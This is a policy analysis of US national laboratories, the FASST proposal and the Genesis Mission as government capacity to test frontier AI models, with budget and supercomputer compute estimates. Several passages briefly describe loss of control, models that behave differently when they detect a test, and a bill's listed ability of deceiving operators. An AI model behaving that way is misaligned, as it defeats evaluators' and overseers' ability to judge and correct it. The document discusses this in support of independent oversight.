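# National laboratories and public supercomputers as a source of government AI capacity independent of companies

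## The national laboratories and what independence from AI companies means

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories. The oldest go back to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Today their work ranges from particle physics to maintaining nuclear weapons, and several house some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Since 2024 the department has also promoted them as a place for the government to do advanced AI work.

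The national laboratories attract interest largely because officials who have to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous must rely mostly on the account of the company that built it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Officials face the same problem when they ask how well a company guards its models against theft. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, nobody can say exactly how secure each of the leading companies is. For Google, the article cites the company's own documentation for Gemini 2.5, in which Google claims alignment with the second-lowest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND set out in 2024.

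OpenAI accepts that governments need reliable information about how companies develop and evaluate frontier AI, and says in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that private companies should not settle questions of frontier risk alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's plan depend on prerequisites that the plan does not state. Whoever carries out these evaluations needs computers, staff and permission. If the government is to do so without relying on the companies, the national laboratories are the obvious place to look.

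### Science laboratories and weapons laboratories

Ten of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories belong to its Office of Science, among them Argonne near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Berkeley in California. The office conducts most of the department's basic research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024).

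Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes as a separately organised agency inside the department. These three design nuclear warheads and keep the existing ones in working order. (The remaining four laboratories, Idaho, Savannah River, the National Laboratory of the Rockies and the National Energy Technology Laboratory, answer to other parts of the department.)

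The three weapons laboratories spent $10.9 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, more than the $8.5 billion spent by all ten science laboratories together, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026). Basic research made up a little over half of the science laboratories' spending and about 6% of the weapons laboratories'. Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, received more than a quarter of its federal money from the Department of Defense.

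The split matters for AI because much of what a tester must know to judge whether a model helps with building a nuclear weapon is secret, and the people who know it work at NNSA's laboratories. The same secrecy limits who may read the result.

### Who employs, who directs and who pays

Sixteen of the laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the National Laboratory Directors' Council (2021) lists as government-operated.

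Under this arrangement the government owns the site and equipment, and the Department of Energy signs a "management and operating" contract with a university, a nonprofit body or a firm. The operator employs the scientists and manages daily operations. The University of California operates Berkeley, Stanford operates the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and a subsidiary of Honeywell operates Sandia, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). None of the operators develops frontier AI models. Gallo (2026) points out in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to the staff, because they are not civil servants. According to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, operators can attract leading scientists who would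 probably not work for a government laboratory, though this may not extend to people whom AI companies also want to hire.

The government decides what the laboratories work on. The Department of Energy's contract for its Berkeley laboratory requires the University of California to carry out the missions and programmes that the department assigns. This model dates from the 1940s. The department's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) reproduces a 1951 comparison of the operators to the branch offices of an industrial company, where head office sets the objectives and the branch does the work. The guide also quotes the Supreme Court, which held in 1982 that operators have "substantial autonomy" in operations and purchasing.

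The extent of the laboratories' autonomy in practice is open to dispute. Every contractor-run laboratory has a field office of federal employees who supervise its daily operations. In a 2013 report cited by Gallo, three think tanks that seldom agree (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation) complained that the department double-checks decisions that research teams should make themselves. The department can also replace a laboratory's operator. It did so at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems, although the University of California had a share in both the old and new management.

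The laboratories' funding is overwhelmingly public. The 16 contractor-run laboratories are all federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal category covering 41 institutions across the government. Federal agencies paid for 98.4% of the research at these centers in fiscal year 2025, and businesses paid for 0.8%. Los Alamos took more business money than any other Department of Energy laboratory with published figures, and that money was about 1% of its total. The laboratories therefore do not depend on AI companies for funding, but they do work with them. The department names OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA as partners in the Genesis Mission, its AI-for-science programme.

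FFRDC status brings duties as well as funding. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires such a center to act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence" and to be free of organisational conflicts of interest. In return, the center gets unusual access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data. It may not use this access to compete with private firms, so a company can share confidential material with a laboratory with some assurance that it is not helping a competitor.

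That rule concerns independence from commercial interests. A laboratory is not independent of the government, since it must disclose all its affairs to the agency that sponsors it. It may work for other agencies when the private sector cannot do the work. This matters for AI because the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), belongs to the Commerce Department rather than the Energy Department. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the two departments' joint work with classified data to a 2024 memorandum between them.

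The same regulation reserves FFRDCs for needs that neither the agencies themselves nor existing contractors can meet as effectively. This makes it harder to justify having a laboratory build frontier models than having it examine them. Companies already build such models, so a laboratory that proposed to build one would have to explain why the government should not simply buy access. It could cite secrecy, for example, or the wish to study a model whose whole history is known. But a company cannot supply a disinterested examination of its own model.

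### How companies make a model, and how anyone tests it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token, or fragment of text, over trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the predictions slightly better. Post-training, which is usually smaller, then uses examples, ratings and practice tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, writes software or refuses certain requests.

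Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text, a common rule of thumb puts the training cost at

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D.

Running a finished model, unlike training it, leaves the weights fixed and takes about 2 × N operations for each token the model reads or writes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its refusals, so most companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send in questions. The company can then see the traffic, apply its filters and cut a customer off. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run these open-weight models.

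An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the tester wrote poor prompts or gave the model no tools, or that the model refused because it was trained to. Elicitation is the work of ruling out those other explanations through better prompts, software tools or further training. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and testers can't tell from the score alone that this has happened.

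Testing a model for misuse takes different expertise from testing it for loss of control. Misuse means that a person gets the model's help with something harmful, such as producing a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Misuse testers must know the hazardous subject well enough to tell useful help from plausible nonsense, and the national laboratories can credibly claim that knowledge. Testing for loss of control involves watching how a model behaves when it has tools and some freedom to act, and considering that it may behave differently when it detects a test. This requires AI specialists with deep access to the model. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and against cyber threats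 to the power grid, but not testing for loss of control.

### Five things a government could have

"Independent capacity" runs together several possessions that a government can acquire separately.

| Possession | What it makes possible | How companies can still have a hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Training and running models on machines under government control | Companies design the chips and build the machines |
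| Trained models | Using and studying a model that no company can withdraw | The weights may be a company's open-weight release |
| Expert staff | Designing tests, eliciting abilities, interpreting results | Companies compete for the same people and know their own models best |
| Access to company models | Examining the systems that people actually use | The company may choose the version, the time and the terms |
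| Authority to publish or act | Turning a finding into a warning, a condition or a prohibition | An agreement with the company may restrict disclosure |

Suppose a laboratory owns one of the world's fastest supercomputers but has no frontier model weights. Its scientists can train smaller models of their own and run any open-weight model. If an official asks them whether a company's newest model could help someone attack the power grid, the supercomputer is of almost no use, because the weights are on the company's servers and the laboratory has to ask the company for access.

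Access differs from the other items in the table because the thing being examined always comes from a company. Independent access can only mean that the company cannot refuse the examination or decide what the examiners see. Authority is also different, because the laboratories cannot acquire it by hiring or building. Congress or the executive branch has to grant it, and a laboratory that has an alarming result but no permission to release it depends on its sponsor to act.

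### Training a model and testing one

Testing a frontier model takes far less computing than training one. By the rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine with a peak speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40% (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) would need about 174 days of continuous running. An evaluation in which the finished model reads and writes a billion tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/30,000 of the training total. The same machine would need under ten minutes at the same utilisation, or about an hour and a half at a tenth of it.

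If T is the number of tokens in the test, the ratio of training compute to testing compute is 3D/T, whatever the size of the model. The ratio is higher for companies' largest training runs, which are far bigger than this example. Long tests lower it. If many copies of a model work in parallel on software tasks for days and process a trillion tokens in total, the ratio falls to 30. Such a test takes a lot of compute, but still a small fraction of what the developer used for training.

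Testing requires access to the model and people who understand both the model and the hazard. A government that could never match the companies' computing could therefore still test their models well, and training a respectable model of its own would teach it little about what a company's model can do. Experience in training models does help with testing, because some elicitation involves further training and people who have trained large models have a better idea of where a hidden ability might lie. For a testing programme, this experience may be the best reason for a laboratory to train models at all, and training models well short of the frontier would provide much of it.

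## What FASST and the Genesis Mission were set up to do

In 2024 the US government already expected that building AI systems would help it understand them. That July, the Biden administration's Energy Department proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Its 17 national laboratories would work with universities and companies to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is mostly about batteries, power grids and fusion, but it also promises "insight into properties of AI systems at scale" and work on safety, security and privacy.

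That kind of insight is hard to get from outside. Some abilities appear only when models grow past a certain size. A team that has trained a series of increasingly large models can look for early signs of a new ability and try to forecast what the next model will do, while a customer sees only the finished product. The argument is weaker, however, if the government's models are far smaller than the companies' own, because its scientists then have to extrapolate to the sizes at which the newest abilities appear or ask the companies.

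### The Department of Energy AI Act

The bill that would have given FASST a legal basis and a budget was the US Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Joe Manchin of West Virginia introduced in 2024. It divided the programme into four components:

- collecting and cleaning scientific data, open and classified, for training AI;
- developing and buying computers, and building testbeds for new hardware and software;
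- building "safe and trustworthy" models, including foundation models (large models trained on broad data that others can adapt) for open science and for national security;
- adapting those models to particular problems in science, energy and security.

The computers were to support "trustworthy frontier AI systems", and the bill counted any model with more than a trillion weights as frontier AI, so its sponsors evidently wanted more than specialised scientific tools. The department was also to hire and train at least 500 new researchers and set up at least eight AI centers at the laboratories.

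The bill would also have created a programme to evaluate and mitigate the risks of AI systems, in consultation with the Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The energy secretary would have had to draw up a list of dangerous abilities, including at least the seven named in the bill. Most of the seven concern misuse, such as helping with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, writing malware or producing classified information. Two concern loss of control. One is deceiving a human operator or acting against the operator's goals, and the other is acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The department's 2024 list of AI tests left out loss of control, so the bill would have widened the department's job considerably.

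Even so, the bill did little to secure the risk programme. It guaranteed each AI center at least $30 million a year and reserved at least 10% of the money for education and training, but set no minimum for work on risk. The section on risk also gave the department no power to demand a company's model. A secretary with little interest in the subject could have met the bill's requirements with a list of risks and a small team.

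The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in a separate law. The bill had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025, so it lapsed. FASST itself "never got beyond the planning stage", according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

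### Executive Order 14363

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and places it in a "race for global technology dominance". The Department of Energy's launch release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), sets a target of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

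The order centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which the energy secretary must build and run. The platform has six components. The first is computing, from both the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services. The second is AI frameworks for modelling and analysis, including agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) that explore designs and evaluate experiments. The third is computational tools for prediction, simulation and design. The fourth is foundation models for particular scientific fields, and the fifth is secure access to government, open and proprietary data. The sixth is equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing.

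Much of the Genesis Mission resembles FASST. Both programmes use the laboratories' data and computers to train AI models. Genesis places more emphasis on agents and robotic laboratories, and its order covers "domain-specific" foundation models, while the Senate bill for FASST also included frontier systems.

The order sets a series of deadlines for the secretary:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
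| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available federal computing, storage and networks, and resources available through industry partners |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments and manufacturing |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
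| One year (24 November), then annually | Report to the president |

The Genesis Mission was designed to involve companies from the start. The secretary must set up ways to collaborate with outside partners that have "advanced AI, data, or computing capabilities", using standard agreements for research, data use and model sharing. He must also write policies on who owns and may sell the results, protect trade secrets, and vet anyone who wants to use the platform. These clauses protect the government's assets from its partners, but the order contains no matching procedure for examining the models that partners bring. However, a general requirement to meet federal cybersecurity and supply-chain security standards would give the department a reason to check a model before giving it access to classified data.

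The order does not direct the department to assess the risks of frontier models. The annual report must cover the platform's condition, the integration of the laboratories, the users, the scientific results, the partnerships, and any new authority the secretary thinks he needs. The report goes to the president through his science adviser and budget director, whereas the Senate bill required a yearly report to Congress on findings and spending.

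### The first year

Funding began within weeks. At a House hearing in December 2025, Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, announced $320 million in awards. The awards were for the American Science Cloud, a shared computing and data environment for researchers, and for groups of laboratories that would develop scientific models, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Most of the money went to the laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025).

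The department then published 26 challenges, more than the 20 the order required. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* lists work on the power grid, particle accelerators, automated laboratories and microelectronics among them. IFP found that the challenges drew largely on research already under way at the laboratories, and urged the department to choose fewer because the Manhattan Project had a single goal. The security challenges cover nuclear weapons, nuclear deterrence and the detection of nuclear threats. None of the 26, as IFP summarizes them, concerns the misuse of frontier models or the loss of control over them.

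In July 2026 the department chose its first 278 research projects. The 342 participating institutions included 16 of the 17 national laboratories, 142 universities and 157 companies, according to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics. On 8 October the department added 12 larger projects, worth $159 million in total, and six small ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297.

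"Super Intelligence" in that title is the department's new term for AI, not a reference to systems that surpass humans. One of the October projects will build a detailed computer model of an experimental fusion device, and others will speed up particle physics calculations or help run accelerators. According to the descriptions in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), all 12 projects concern science or engineering, and none tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

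A risk task might also have entered the programme through its consortium or Gil's dealings with Congress. The Genesis Mission Consortium brings companies, universities and other bodies into the work, and the Department of Energy (2026) lists a working group on "AI model development and validation" among its activities. In a scientific programme, validation usually means checking whether a model's predictions are right, not whether the model is dangerous. At the December hearing, lawmakers asked Gil about the dangers of agents without limits and about adversaries who might reverse-engineer Genesis models. He promised to do "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating". FedScoop also quotes him as saying that the only way he could see the mission failing was by not moving fast enough.

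It is unclear whether the department met the 270-day deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reports that Gil had promised a first usable version of the platform during 2026. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the department had unveiled the platform by November. But the order calls for a demonstration that the platform works on at least one of the national challenges. The closest public description of this dates from the December hearing, when Gil told lawmakers about an automated workflow that takes a scientist's question, books supercomputer time, analyses the output and starts an experiment. That suggests the parts existed early, but it doesn't establish that they worked together on a challenge by 21 August. The order also softens the deadline,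 since the secretary need only "seek to" hold the demonstration, and only if he has the money.

The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026. The order does not require anyone to publish it, so the secretary could have delivered it on time without the public seeing it. It is unclear whether he has delivered it.

### What the $5 billion contains

AIP reports that the largest award to the 278 Genesis projects is $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total, which implies roughly $300 million for all of them. News reports in July 2026 described Genesis as a $5 billion programme, and the summary to Stan (2026), *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, is easy to misread as giving that figure as the cost of the projects.

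The $5 billion is what about 15 federal agencies have committed to the mission as a whole, according to FedScoop. Company contributions come on top of it. The public figures account for only part of the federal sum:

| Source | Amount | Nature of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, December 2025 | $320 million | Awards for the science cloud and scientific models |
| Energy Department, July and October 2026 | $434 million | 297 project awards, some lasting three years |
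| Defense Department | Over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027 | Planned commitments |
| NASA | Over $100 million | An estimate for the next few years |
| Consortium and industry partners | Over $800 million by July and $2.5 billion by November | Computing, access to models, tokens and other contributions |

The $434 million comes from UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which relays a report by Science News. The July figures for defence, NASA and the consortium are from AIP. Even if every federal entry in the table counts toward the $5 billion, they account for only about $2.4 billion of it. More than half of that $2.4 billion is money the Defense Department planned to commit in fiscal 2027. Other agencies, perhaps including the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, presumably supply the rest of the $5 billion.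 Some of the total may also be existing research that an agency now counts as part of Genesis.

Most of the Energy Department's early Genesis money came from its regular annual budget or from funds that the laboratories set aside for their own research, according to IFP. Congress had added only $150 million for civilian AI work and $115 million for the NNSA, both in the One Big Beautiful Bill of 2025. The department's two sets of awards total about $754 million, some of it spread over several years, while FASST would have had up to $2.4 billion each year.

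Partner commitments are harder to value. Google's share of the July figure was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens. These credits pay for use of a company's models on its own machines, and the company keeps the weights. The later figure of $2.5 billion may also count different things from the $800 million, so it is a poor guide to growth. In exchange for their contributions, consortium members get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA were among the first 24 organisations to sign agreements, and by November the consortium had about 70 members.

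Gil acknowledges that the mission is short of money and sees companies as part of the solution. "That's why partnerships are important", he told FedScoop. Whenever Congress declines to provide funding, the programme relies more on the firms whose models officials would most want to examine.

### The dispute over other research

Many physicists suspect that Genesis also draws on their budgets. In 2026 the department reorganised its Office of Science, and every physicist ScienceInsider spoke to expected programmes to be squeezed to help pay for Genesis. Cho had earlier reported fears that new offices for AI and fusion would take over parts of the Office of Science and leave it with whatever nobody else wanted.

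The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which sets out the president's budget request, asks for $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.10 billion less than the year before. It also asks for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build new supercomputers. The cut and the new funding are close enough in size to look like a transfer, but the figures don't prove that one paid for the other. According to AIP, the request would cut advanced computing research by 1% and Earth and environmental modelling by 76%, and would shift what remained of the modelling toward AI and Genesis.

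Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, called the Genesis grants a good thing but worried that they came alongside a proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, won Genesis money after his federal grant programme ended abruptly in January 2026. He could do this because his laboratory already developed AI for designing genomes (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*), so Genesis would not have been an option for a biologist with no use for AI.

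In a November 2026 interview with Zhang (2026), published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

The evidence supports part of the charge that the department is "diverting" money. Congress blocked the most obvious route for a transfer when both chambers refused the $1.2 billion for the new office, and the House bill gave the Office of Science $8.5 billion, a small increase, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026). A Senate draft in November capped Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million, which would also limit how much the department could move. Until Congress settles the budget, the department is working at the previous year's level. If a new programme grows while the total stays flat, other work has to shrink, unless the new programme is existing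 work under a new name. IFP's account suggests some of each. The dispute over "diverting" is therefore partly about wording, since relabelling a laboratory's existing AI project takes money from no one, unlike replacing a nuclear physics grant with an AI grant.

### Whether the governance purpose survived

Genesis looks like FASST's scientific programme without the work on AI risk. It kept the data, computers and scientific models but left out the list of dangerous abilities, the research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and the report to Congress. The reason may be political, since the Senate bill built on an executive order by President Biden that gave the department a role in assessing AI, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

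FASST's risk mandate existed only in a bill, so the Genesis order did not abolish an existing programme by leaving it out. The omission also does not forbid the laboratories from taking on the task elsewhere, for instance through the Energy Department's existing work with the Commerce Department on classified tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, says it intends to join the Genesis consortium, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026). Still, the omission is large for a mission whose sponsors call it the government's central effort in AI for science.

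A defender of Genesis could reply that the skills its scientists gain matter more than its mandate. Scientists who train models, prepare data and run agents on real equipment learn how such systems fail. They also have to decide whether a commercial frontier model does better than one of their own on a given scientific problem, and that comparison is a test of capability. In an emergency, the government could reassign these people.

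This is partly right, and it applies more to some projects than to others. A model that predicts the structure of RNA does not converse, refuse requests or detect that it is being tested, so building one gives little practice in drawing hidden abilities out of a general-purpose assistant. The agent projects offer more relevant practice. One October award pays for an automated assistant that will help tune equipment at a rare-isotope facility in Michigan, and its developers have good reason to notice if it departs from its instructions. But they will want to fix the fault and return to the physics. Nobody has asked them to work out what the same fault would mean in a system with more freedom, or to report it to an official.

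The structure of the awards also makes it harder to turn Genesis into a reserve of testers. Most of the July grants last nine months. Excluding the 12 large October awards and the $60 million nuclear project, the average grant is about $760,000, enough to fund a small team for a short time. The department's new fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, with $20 million planned for fiscal 2027, will place each student both at a national laboratory or other department facility and with an industry partner. The fellowship may produce good scientists, but it also introduces them to employers who can pay far more than a laboratory. By contrast, the department itself was to hire and train the 500 researchers in the Senate bill.

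The evidence suggests that the governance purpose was dropped as an official task and that Genesis replaces it only in part, by training some people who could be useful to a testing programme. They mainly lack an instruction to do that work. A programme of this size could easily include a modest evaluation team, although the team would still need access to the companies' models. The energy secretary can already give the instruction through the order, which requires him to review the list of challenges every year in light of "emerging national needs". He could propose the assessment of frontier models as the next challenge.

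## How much computing the laboratories have and who owns it

The Energy Department's plans for AI relied on very large computers from the start. According to Lockwood's *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt* (2024), the department's request for public comment on FASST listed "Frontier-Scale AI Computing Infrastructure and Platforms" as one of the programme's four pillars.

Three of the four fastest machines on the public ranking of supercomputers are in the department's laboratories. They were designed for scientific simulation, and they are small compared with the clusters that companies now use for AI training. The one laboratory machine that would be comparable to a large company cluster is still being planned, and the laboratory hopes that private investors will pay for most of it.

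### The machines

The laboratories' machines do most of their AI work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The table gives each machine's speed in exaflops (10¹⁸ FLOP per second). It has two speed columns because simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process much faster. A dash means no confirmed figure is available.

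| Machine | Laboratory | GPUs | 64-bit speed, measured (exaflops) | Peak speed for AI training (exaflops) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | AMD MI300A | 1.81 | – | Running |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X, 75,264 units | About 1.3 | 14 (16-bit) | Running |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel GPU Max | About 1 | – | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X, just over 4,000 | 0.22 | 20 (8-bit), about 10 (16-bit) | Opened in November 2026 |
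| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA Blackwell, 10,000 | – | About 22 (16-bit) | Still in planning in June 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA Blackwell, 100,000 | – | About 225 (16-bit) | Still in planning in June 2026; 200 MW |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | – | – | On order |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | – | – | On order; full deployment in 2027 and 2028 |
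| Veritas | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | – | – | Announced in June 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | – | – | On order; delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |

The measured speeds come from the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a Chinese machine, LineShine, leads the list, ahead of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. Each of Frontier's AMD chips contains two units that software treats as separate GPUs, so its 75,264 units are 37,632 chips. The 16-bit figures for Frontier and the two Blackwell machines are the number of GPUs multiplied by the peak speed of each.

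The planned machines have a poor record of arriving on time. In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, and Argonne National Laboratory promised in *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* that construction would begin immediately. At the end of June 2026, Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". Lux arrived in mid-November rather than early 2026, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

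The Los Alamos machines matter for work on secret material. IT-Online's *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (2026) describes Mission as a machine for national security and Vision as one for open science, including foundation models and AI agents. NNSA (2026) expected Los Alamos to receive a first server with the new NVIDIA processor in summer 2026, for testing. Argonne is also adding three smaller NVIDIA systems. Minerva and Tara are for running finished models, which is closer to what a testing team does, and Janus is for training staff.

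### Why the published speeds mislead

The TOP500 measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits. Simulations of a reactor or a star need that precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. A language model can be trained with much less precise numbers because each adjustment to its weights is only approximate.

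Some chips speed up much more than others when they use less precise numbers, so a machine's rank is a bad guide to its value for AI. Lux entered the list in 14th place with about a sixth of Frontier's speed. At 16-bit precision, its peak is about 10 exaflops against Frontier's 14, although it has roughly a ninth as many chips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists Lux at 0.317 exaflops for 64-bit work, 20 for 8-bit and 40 for 4-bit, so published speeds for the same machine can differ by a factor of 126. TechRadar found that these figures agree with AMD's specifications for a single chip.

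The ranking also leaves out most of the companies' machines. ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?* points out that the list includes only machines whose owners run the test and submit the result. Developers of frontier models have little reason to do so. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a big AI cloud provider. The laboratories' high places are therefore very weak evidence of how they compare with AI companies.

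Scott Atchley, the chief technology officer of Oak Ridge's computing facility, defends the list by saying that real scientific jobs on Frontier have exceeded an exaflop. That is a fair defence of the ranking as a guide to simulation. Jack Dongarra, who helped create the test, conceded in 2002 that it reports "just one application and one number".

Chip makers' announcements, by contrast, overstate training capacity. NVIDIA and Oracle credited Solstice and Equinox with a combined 2,200 exaflops, a figure that needs "a little decoding", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each of their 110,000 GPUs, roughly nine times a Blackwell GPU's peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ in ordinary 16-bit training.

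Most of the gap comes from assuming 4-bit numbers, which a chip can process about four times as fast as 16-bit ones. The rest probably comes from counting a shortcut that skips zeros among the weights. This shortcut doubles the figure again, but developers seldom use it in training. Four-bit arithmetic is mainly useful for running a finished model, and Oak Ridge labels Lux's 4-bit speed accordingly.

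### How long a frontier training run would take

With the right peak speed, the length of a training run follows from one formula:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation).

The largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025 was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Suppose that a laboratory wanted to repeat a run of that size on Frontier. Each of the 75,264 GPU units has a peak of about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A utilisation of one-third is about what Oak Ridge scientists reached in a study of large-scale training on the machine. The calculation is then

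5 × 10²⁶ / (75,264 × 1.9 × 10¹⁴ × 1/3) ≈ 1.05 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about three years and four months with the whole machine doing nothing else. For 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, the number planned for Solstice, it is

5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 1/3) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 77 days. The misleading speeds give very different answers. Frontier's measured 64-bit speed would imply a run of about 12 years, and NVIDIA's figure for Blackwell would shorten Solstice's run to about nine days.

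Equinox would need a little over two years at the same utilisation. Lux would need nearly two and a half years, even if the whole run used 8-bit numbers. So none of the laboratory machines running in late 2026 whose training speeds are available could repeat a 2025 frontier run in a useful time.

These estimates are optimistic because parts fail during long runs and utilisation tends to drop as more chips have to exchange data. At 20% utilisation, Solstice would need about 129 days. Developers also use a great deal of computing on experiments before the final run, so a laboratory would need the machine for much longer than the formula gives.

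The example also does not show how much computing a current model requires, and no estimates exist for the closed models of 2026. If one of them took ten times as much computing as Grok 4, even Solstice would need more than two years to train it.

Frontier could meet smaller goals. Training the model with 100 billion weights described earlier takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy the whole machine for about 15 days. A very long test, in which such a model processed a trillion tokens, would take about 12 hours at one-third utilisation, or five days at a tenth of that utilisation.

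Memory is not a major obstacle either. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte, and each of Lux's 500 or so nodes (boxes with eight GPUs) has 2.3 terabytes of fast GPU memory. A testing team could run one copy per node, with room left for the text each copy is processing. The laboratories therefore have enough computing to test frontier models if someone gives them the weights.

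### The department's figure of four zettaflops

The Energy Department's *About the Genesis Mission* claims a much larger total for the department's supercomputers, more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 exaflops) at only about 230 MW of power. A footnote says these are "low precision" operations, but the department doesn't name the machines, specify the precision, or separate machines in use from those on order.

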